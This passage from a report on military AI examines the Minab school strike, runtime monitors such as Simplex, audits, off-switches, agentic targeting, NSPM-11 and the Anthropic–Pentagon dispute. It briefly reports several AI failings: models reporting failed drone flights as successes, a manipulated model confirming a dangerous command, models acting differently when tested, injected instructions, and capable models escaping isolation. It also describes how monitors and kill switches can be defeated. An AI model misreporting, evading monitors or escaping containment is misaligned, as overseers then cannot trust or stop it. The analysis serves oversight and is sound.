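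The claim that the military ignored a warning is less certain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It links the failure to databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose spokesperson did not directly address the reported flaws. An analyst who read the note and approved the target anyway would have failed in judgement or discipline, but if the note never reached the people choosing targets, more time with the file might not have helped them.

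The most disputed claim is that reliance on AI contributed to the strike. O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. But unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

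Palantir's statement is weak evidence while the relevant records remain secret. Maven may also have contributed to the mistake while working as designed, by showing an old entry in a picture that appeared current. Maven supported nearly every American strike, so it would have been involved in the correct ones too, and its wide use does not show that it caused this mistake.

### What the inquiries have found

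The United States opened a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside CENTCOM. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since. An official told CNN that the delay was because events needed further examination. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

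A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission concluded that American forces aimed at the building deliberately, though this does not mean they knew it was a school. The finding concerns how people verified the target, so it does not depend on what part AI played.

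Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments on over-reliance give that warning some support, though their results are mixed. But the warning is about AI targeting in general, and is not evidence of what the person who approved the Minab strike saw.

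Minab might be part of a wider pattern that falls under the bias principle. If a database is slow to record that former military buildings have become schools or clinics, its errors will fall mainly on the civilians who now use them. One building is not enough to establish such a pattern, but investigators could compare every fixed target on the list with recent images and count how many had changed use. The Decoder mentions a similar safeguard, an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would refer mismatches to a person.

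The military's response after the strike matters most for governability. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a missile strike on the school site. Staff could then have suspended other targets that depended on equally old entries until someone had checked them, but whether they did is not public. Hudson complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

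### Why the causes are hard to separate

The two cases support different explanations. In Gaza, the best evidence concerns command policy. Two separate investigations support the claim that the military raised its limit on civilian deaths, and the military admits that its rules changed. There is also testimony about a biased model, but no data. At Minab, old data is the most likely cause, and there is no public evidence that a model misjudged the building. Speed could have made things worse in both wars, but the only reported review time is one Israeli officer's 20 seconds.

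These causes can also combine. An up-to-date database entry might have saved the school in Minab. So might a rule requiring a recent photograph of every target, or enough time for a reviewer to look for one. If all of these were missing, it makes little sense to single one out as the real cause. Human error also does not rule out the software as a cause, since people choose which data it uses and how it displays that data's age.

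Mistakes like this happened before Maven became so important. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes an American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Neither strike shows whether AI makes such errors more or less common, because that would require knowing how many targets were identified with and without AI, and how many of each were wrong.

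Casualty totals cannot isolate the effect of AI either. In October 2023, Israel widened its use of AI, raised the limit on civilian deaths and began attacking much faster, all within a few weeks, so any of these changes could explain a rise in deaths. Shabibi faced the same difficulty in Somalia.

Investigators with access to the records could rerun the Minab file through the same software with a current database entry and see whether the site still came up as a target. They could also give the original file to new reviewers, allowing some one minute and others 30, and giving some a recent satellite image. If the reviewers with 30 minutes missed the school as often as those with one, and those with the image caught it, lack of time would not be the main explanation.

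Such tests depend on records of what the software displayed, how old each source was and how long the reviewer had the file open. Larry Lewis, the former adviser who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that militaries cannot say whether their tools make things better or worse unless they assess the effects of AI-supported operations. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would help prevent civilian harm.

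## How can people stop or correct a system that is already in use?

Soon after the missile hit the school in Minab, the American military had evidence that something had gone wrong. To act on such evidence, people need ways to halt a system, restrict what it does next and undo what it has already done. Engineers have good ways to control machines that move, and with one design they can prove that an aircraft will stay within a limit. Advice from software is harder to control because its errors can go unnoticed and it soon leaves the software that produced it.

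### Limits on area, time and task

The simplest control is a limit that people set before a system starts work. For example, a drone may have to stay inside a boundary on the map (a geofence), land by a certain hour and do nothing except film. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons.

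Decision-support software can have similar limits. If testers have checked a ranking tool in only one district, developers can make it reject names from anywhere else. They can also make its approval expire after 90 days, or block a tool approved for vehicles from ranking people. A cap on nominations would stop the software from releasing more names than reviewers have time to check. Ordinary software can enforce these limits because places, dates and numbers are easy to record. The limits keep the tool from being used in untested conditions, but its recommendations can still be wrong.

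### A simple controller behind a learned one

A machine has to respond to some limits before it reaches them, since a fast drone that starts braking at the boundary will cross it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the Simplex design, which deals with this problem using three components. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the drone, and nobody has to trust it. A much simpler safe controller may do little more than brake and hover. A runtime monitor, separate from the high-performance controller, selects which of the two is in charge.

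The monitor's decision depends on whether the machine could still recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no brakes can save it. A state, meaning a combination of position, speed and similar quantities, is recoverable only if the safe controller could take over there and keep the machine within its limits from then on. Let A be the set of allowed states, and let φ(t, x) be the state the machine reaches t seconds after the safe controller takes over in state x. The set of recoverable states is then

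R = {x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0}.

Many times a second, the monitor calculates the state that the learned controller's next command would lead to. If that state is in R, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

To prove that this works, suppose the machine starts in R. Every command the monitor lets through leads to another state in R. When the monitor rejects a command, the machine is still in R, so by definition the safe controller can keep it within its limits. The machine therefore never leaves the allowed states, whatever the learned controller outputs.

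This proof does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers therefore do not have to repeat it when they change the controller, but they do have to measure error rates again for every new version.

Building a backup controller that is provably safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves that a variant of the design stays safe even if the backup controller is sometimes wrong. The monitor checks each backup plan before relying on it and keeps the last good plan in case the next one fails.

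### What the guarantee assumes

Suppose a drone is flying towards a boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and the switch together take half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake. Its position reading may also be wrong by 3 metres. The safe controller must therefore take over at a distance of at least

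v × t + v²/(2a) + e = 10 + 40 + 3 = 53 metres,

where v is the speed, t the delay, a the braking and e the position error.

Each term is an assumption that can be wrong. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and may end up 10 metres over the line. If an enemy fakes the satellite navigation signal, the monitor may calculate that the drone is safely inside the boundary when it has already left. The proof is still valid in both cases, but it assumes the wrong braking or position.

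Designers can allow for a wider range of conditions, but this reduces performance. If they assume that wind could cut the drone's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the safe controller must take control 113 metres from the boundary, so the drone can no longer fly at full speed towards the edge of a small area.

The guarantee also holds only if the monitor, the safe controller and the hardware work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the learned controller and the monitor in isolated parts of the same chip, so that an attack on the AI software would not reach the monitor. Limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, an example Hobbs and colleagues describe. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may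 cross the fence to avoid the ground.

### Tests in the air

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the best operational record. In this case, the human pilot is the controller that has not been fully verified. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

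The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, while the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The system relies on a stored terrain map, which is reasonable to trust because terrain rarely changes, whereas a target database goes out of date much faster.

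There is less evidence for learned controllers. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, flew a small drone through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air bouncing off the walls pushed it around. A monitor used recent disturbances to predict where the drone might end up, and replaced the learned controller's unsafe commands with those of a conventional controller. Because the monitor did not always assume the worst possible disturbance, the learned controller could fly the drone more of the time without compromising safety. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. It would presumably not cover the blast from a nearby explosion either.

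Assured Autonomy presents a demonstration, partly funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which a learned component for taxiing aircraft had a simulated defect. The runtime monitor intervened and kept the system safe.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models command drones through a server that checked every command. No drone left its permitted area in 110 trials of the geofence. The models declined to send the drone outside the area in 48 trials, and the server blocked the command in the other 62. By the rule of three, 62 trials without a failure show only that the fence's failure rate is likely below about 5%. Testing also revealed defects in the safety software, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. The server is a simpler safeguard than Simplex because it mostly refuses commands and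 doesn't hand control to a backup.

The US Air Force has flown AI in the X-62, an experimental fighter. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently during its dogfights but never had to, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is encouraging about the AI, but it is little evidence of how well disengaging it would have worked in an emergency. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 interceptions in eight flights in April 2026. A parallel experiment tested constraints meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by their operators, but the Air Force does not seem to have published how well they worked.

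### Manual override and lost links

A manual override works only if someone notices the danger in time and can reach the controls. The F-16 instructor noticed the danger but could not fly the student's aircraft. The pilot can also override Auto GCAS by interrupting the recovery or turning the system off.

The operator of a remote system needs a radio link to override it, and an enemy can jam that link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the machine will hover, land, return home or carry on when it loses contact. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, a script handed a 38-minute mission to the server and then lost its connection for four minutes, but the mission continued and finished. That is useful for surveying a coastline, but in an attack the commander would be unable to call the drone back during those four minutes. However, if drones always return home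 when they lose contact, an enemy can end any mission by jamming the link.

The best response to lost contact depends on what the machine could do while nobody can reach it. A camera drone might reasonably carry on, but an armed drone that loses contact before an attack should not begin the attack. Ramos Silva and Burke's server follows a similar rule. When its information from the aircraft is out of date, it rejects commands that start new movements but still accepts those that bring the aircraft home.

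A headquarters that is cut off from the network may keep working from yesterday's list of recommended targets, and no correction can reach it. An expiry date on each recommendation would work without a connection. If an entry has not been refreshed within, say, 24 hours, the local software could block it until somebody checks it again.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to advice

A monitor can prove that a drone stayed inside a boundary, given accurate sensors. It cannot prove that a named person is a combatant.

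| What Simplex needs | Drone near a boundary | Recommendation to attack a person |
|---|---|---|
| A precise limit | A line on a map | The person must be a lawful target |
| A way to measure it | Position, to within a few metres | Indirect signs that may be wrong |
| A point from which recovery is possible | Any point where the drone can still stop | Any time before somebody acts on the advice |
| A safe fallback | Brake and hover | Give no advice, which leaves the threat in place |

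*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) explains that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system gives it the relevant facts. No sensor can detect whether somebody is a combatant. The monitor could check that a person's score exceeds 0.9, but the score comes from the model whose judgement is in doubt.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that software can reason correctly from a wrong description of the world, such as one that leaves out a pedestrian. Similarly, a monitor could prove that a planned strike endangers none of the civilians in its database, even though the database omits a family living next door to the target.

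Software can monitor for warning signs, such as one village suddenly supplying half of all nominations. Testers would choose the alarm threshold from experience, and Zheng and colleagues stress that it provides evidence rather than a formal guarantee. Some faults may not cross any threshold. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that parts of battle-management software can interact in unexpected ways and produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

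Having a targeting tool stop giving advice is also a less safe fallback than having a drone hover. The tool can't contribute to a wrongful attack once it stops, but the rocket fire on the other side of the district may continue, and staff may then make hurried decisions without it.

A monitor can, however, enforce rules about how people produce and use advice. It can block any entry without a photograph from the past 30 days, a second source or a named reviewer. But it would still approve an entry if the reviewer misread a recent photograph.

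### How soon would an audit find a fault?

Since no monitor can certify that advice is correct, people have to look for errors themselves. An audit is a closer check of a sample of recommendations. Suppose auditors examine 5% of recommendations, chosen at random, and recognise 80% of the faulty ones they see. The chance that they catch any particular faulty recommendation is

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%.

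On average, therefore, the first faulty recommendation they catch is the 25th. But there is a 36% chance that they miss all of the first 25, and it takes 74 faulty recommendations to give them a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The table shows what happens if the software makes 50 recommendations a day and each audit takes two hours.

| Share audited | Auditors' work per day | Chance of catching a faulty recommendation | First one caught, on average |
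|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 hours | 4% | 25th |
| 20% | 20 hours | 16% | about the 6th |
| 50% | 50 hours | 40% | 2nd or 3rd |
| 100% | 100 hours | 80% | 1st or 2nd |

One error is rarely a good reason to shut a tool down, because even an acceptable tool makes some. A force could instead pause the tool if auditors find five faults in 100 audits. If the force accepts a fault rate of 2% and the tool meets it, this rule would cause an unnecessary pause only about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the rule would trigger a pause about 91% of the time. However, if auditors check 5% of recommendations, they would need an average of 25 days to find the fifth fault, and by then the tool would have produced about 125 faulty recommendations.

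As with reviewers, the 80% could fall close to zero if auditors rely on the same outdated database as the tool. Random sampling also picks few cases from small groups. If one recommendation in ten concerns a member of a minority, auditors would see such a case only once every four days, so a force looking for bias should sample each group separately. Auditors who examine a recommendation only after the attack are too late to prevent that mistake, though they can prevent the next one.

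Auditors need records that do not depend on what the model reports. Of the 124 drone flights that failed in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, the models reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those cases, the server had sent a true but misleading message, most often the word "success" when the aircraft had accepted a command but not yet moved. A log entry reading "target reviewed" could mislead in the same way if it means only that somebody clicked a button. A useful log would record the software version, the age of each source, the score and threshold, what the analyst had on screen and who received the result.

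### Rollback and recall

In the earlier example, a unit discovers on Friday that its ranking tool has been misreading one village since Monday. If a software update caused the fault, staff first have to stop new recommendations and then restore the earlier version. This can be quick. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the software that separates the components can shut down a component that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. But if a company hosts the model, the unit may need the company's help.

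The earlier version may bring back a weakness that the update fixed. It will also repeat the error if the cause was a faulty map rather than the new software. Staff should therefore restore the old data and threshold along with the old software, run this week's cases through it, and check that the village's errors disappear.

Rolling a tool back to an earlier version changes only its future recommendations. Suppose it recommended 200 targets before the rollback. The unit has already attacked 20 of them, sent 60 to other headquarters and kept 120 on its own list. If each entry records the software version that produced it, staff can freeze the 120 within minutes. The 60 are harder to recall, because other people must receive the withdrawal and act on it. If withdrawal notices pass through three offices, and each forwards 90% of those it receives, only about 73% reach their destination.

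Nobody can undo the 20 attacks. Staff can only find out who died, preserve the evidence and check whether the same fault affects targets still on the list. Even if staff remove an entry from the list, an officer who has read that a man is a suspected fighter may go on suspecting him.

### What an off-switch costs

Switching off a system removes its benefits along with its errors, sometimes when those benefits are most needed. A ship's crew that shuts down its missile defences after one misidentification may be unable to stop the next missile. Partial measures often make more sense. NATO lists disengagement and deactivation only as examples of the steps its governability principle requires, so a force can also switch to manual mode, raise a threshold or suspend recommendations for one village. A force can usually do without an advisory tool for an hour more easily than a missile defence, although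 a rocket team might escape meanwhile.

An enemy who captures a control station or imitates its signal could use the off switch to disable a system just before an attack. Codes and encryption make this harder, but every extra check can delay a legitimate stop. Any confirmation has to come from somebody outside the system, because when Ramos Silva and Burke's server prompted a manipulated model to confirm a dangerous command, the model did so. Jamming can keep a system running if it stops only on command, or shut it down if it stops whenever it loses the signal.

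Staff may also lose the ability to work without the software. With Maven's help, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the work of a cell of more than 2,000. If Maven failed, those 20 could do only a small part of that work, so their commander may be unable to turn it off even if the off-switch works. Regular exercises without the software would preserve some of the old skills, but they would take up time the software was supposed to save.

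### How easy should deactivation be?

Making a military system easy to turn off can help its users trust it. Auto GCAS's designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off was important to pilots' trust in it. Good controls can also speed up development. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the X-62's safety trip system lets teams update their AI agents and fly them again within hours. When many units use the same model, stopping it quickly also limits how far a shared fault can spread.

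One argument against an easy off-switch is that people may use it to remove protection they need. In a study of Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. An operator under fire might shut down a defence that was working correctly, and an enemy could encourage this by planting evidence of errors.

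A tool that recommends attacks should be easy to pause, while the monitors that restrain it should be hard to disable. An analyst could have the authority to suspend one entry, a duty officer to suspend recommendations for a district, and the commander to stop the whole tool. Restarting it should be harder than stopping it. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, in which the backup stays in control until a set condition is met, such as a person having assessed the problem. Without a similar rule for the recommendation tool, a commander short of targets could turn it back on an hour later with the fault unfixed.

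## Can a military control a general-purpose model made by a company?

A military that can pause its own targeting tool may still depend on a company for the model inside it. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a large AI model that a company makes for many uses and a military adapts to its own tasks. The American military relies heavily on such models. GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

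A military's control over a company's general-purpose model depends partly on whether the model does what its users direct, and partly on who can change, limit or withdraw it. A military can have one kind of control without the other, because a supplier might switch off a model that follows every order, and a military that owns every copy of a model may still be unable to make it follow instructions.

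### How training steers a model

Developers can write a firm rule into ordinary software, such as "reject any entry without a named reviewer". They can't do this inside a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead, they have the model produce several answers to the same request, and people or other software score them. A training program then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common version, developers look for weights that maximise

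average score − β × distance from the original model.

The second term stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly. Because training improves an average, breaking a rule once in 10,000 requests hardly affects the result. The score is also only a stand-in for what the developers want. If graders prefer plans that look complete, the model may learn to write plans that look complete whether or not they are.

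Even a rare fault will occur often if many people use a model. A model that exceeds its authority in one task out of 1,000 will do so about ten times a day if a force gives it 10,000 tasks a day. Models can also behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, so a good test result before deployment may not predict how they behave in use.

Developers don't claim to have guarantees. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

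### When models act as agents

A chatbot responds to its user with text. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a database search, reads the result and then chooses the next action, until it marks the task as finished. It can also pass part of the work to other agents.

The Department of War wants AI agents for targeting. Its January 2026 strategy lists an Agent Network project for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department also wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people want.

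The Department of War's later announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is more cautious. Agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and the Department promises rigorous testing. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying technology for it.

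Even when a commander makes the final decision, the agents make many smaller ones. Suppose one agent searches old reports about the invented district and finds that a building "may have been an arms depot in 2015". A second agent shortens this to "arms depot", a third matches the building with an available aircraft, and a fourth writes three options for attacking it. No agent has officially selected a target, but the commander chooses among the options without seeing the word "may" or the date, and so doesn't know that the identification is old and uncertain.

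Long chains also multiply errors. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

A second agent might catch some mistakes, but if it runs on the same model, it will miss many that the first agent missed. An enemy can also plant text in a document that an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction.

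The most dependable way to limit an agent is to restrict its tools. If an agent can search reports but can't write to the target list, it can't add a name to the list, whatever its training inclines it to do. This works only if the surrounding software has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed OpenAI that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A military therefore shouldn't assume that an ordinary password or network boundary will stop a capable agent.

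Armies also want agents for cyber operations. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the US military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force at Army Cyber Command has also "mapped out" an entire defensive protection team made up of agents. A force can't simply withhold dangerous tools from agents that need them for this work, so control depends more on the agents' training and on people's ability to stop them.

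### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built for stopping its own models. The system tracks every task that runs a model on the company's research computers. Once somebody decides to intervene, it halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It is also designed to stop the models' output if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds start with the decision to halt the agent. An agent that takes one action every two seconds can complete 17 more before it stops. If monitors took ten minutes to notice the problem, the agent would already have completed 300. Faster detection would usually prevent more harm than a faster halt, but it requires computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

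This control is organisational as much as technical. It works because one organisation knows where its models are running, has given somebody the authority to stop them and has built the connection in advance. A military could copy the arrangement, but its models may run in dozens of headquarters, some of them out of contact. It would also have to reconsider what happens when the halt system fails, because a laboratory loses some research time if everything stops, but a headquarters under attack could lose its picture of the battlefield.

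As with a faulty ranking tool, stopping an agent doesn't withdraw the work it has already passed on. If the first agent in the example stops after the fourth has written its options, those options stay on the commander's screen. Each piece of work therefore needs a record of the agents that contributed to it.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

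Neither definition specifies who must be able to steer or control the model. A company that trains a model can shape its internal behaviour far more than a customer who only writes instructions for it. A model could therefore be steerable by its supplier but barely steerable by the military. It could also be barely controllable by the military if only the supplier can see the logs or restore an earlier version.

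Another clause does deal with who holds power. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to

- prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend,
- disable or degrade it, or
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

It isn't quite clear whether government approval would permit the first two as well. The clause is also hard to meet literally, because a company that runs a model on its own computers has the "capability" to switch it off even if a contract forbids it. The government would have to run the model on computers that the company can't reach.

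The clause on modification also conflicts with the Pentagon's wish for speed. The January strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release, and every new model is a material modification. Officials can approve each one in time, but without thorough tests they won't know how the model's behaviour has changed. The supplier may not fully know either, since nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave.

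The memorandum enforces all this through contracts. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires them, and must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. The memorandum also ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and that revision is now overdue.

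### The dispute over Claude

These clauses followed a dispute that had already reached the courts. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

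Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

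The next day, Hegseth publicly instructed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might, for example, expose it to spying or sabotage. The campaign against Iran, in which the military used Claude, began a day later. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

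Most of the official reasons came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The official reasons include no case in which Anthropic had disabled Claude.

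The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrower defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March: blocked the designation for the time being | April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
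| What may follow | Appeals | Rehearing by the full court, which Anthropic requested on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling did not return Claude to military systems, because the other designation remained in force.

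The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly. It held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive if it might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

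Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover deliberate subversion and deception but not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. If the law did cover such a contractor, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

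The majority's point about training is technically sound. Even if Anthropic can't change the copy of Claude that the military has today, it decides how the next one will behave. But the same is true of every company that trains models. At the May hearing, two judges called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model doesn't solve that problem, though it gives the Pentagon a supplier that has agreed not to restrict lawful uses.

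That agreement may also have less effect than it appears to. A limit on use can be a clause in the contract, a refusal that the model learned in training, or a filter in the software around it. An "any lawful use" term removes only the contract clause. The model may still refuse a lawful request because it learned to refuse similar ones in training, and removing that tendency takes more training and new tests. A contract that prohibits autonomous attacks also doesn't stop the model from helping with one if a user asks.

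### Who should draw the line?

The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a system the military depends on and reserves control over its lawful uses. This is a serious concern. If three suppliers defined "autonomous" differently, a commander might have to check which model permitted which mission, and might learn of a disagreement only after the mission had begun.

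In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. This is a narrower claim than saying companies should set military policy. One can believe that a company shouldn't restrict lawful operations and still object to the government labelling it a security threat for refusing to sign. A buyer who can't agree on terms with a supplier usually buys from someone else.

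The Pentagon also turned to other companies, which agreed to "lawful operational use" of their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. This shows a weakness in leaving the limits to suppliers, because Anthropic's two prohibitions applied only to Claude and the military could avoid them by changing models.

Another weakness of "any lawful use" is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks NSPM-11 settles who controls a deployed system but not whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress may set the limits on its use. He wants Congress to set them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change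 in the memorandum in the same article. He approves of its emphasis on accountable commanders but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

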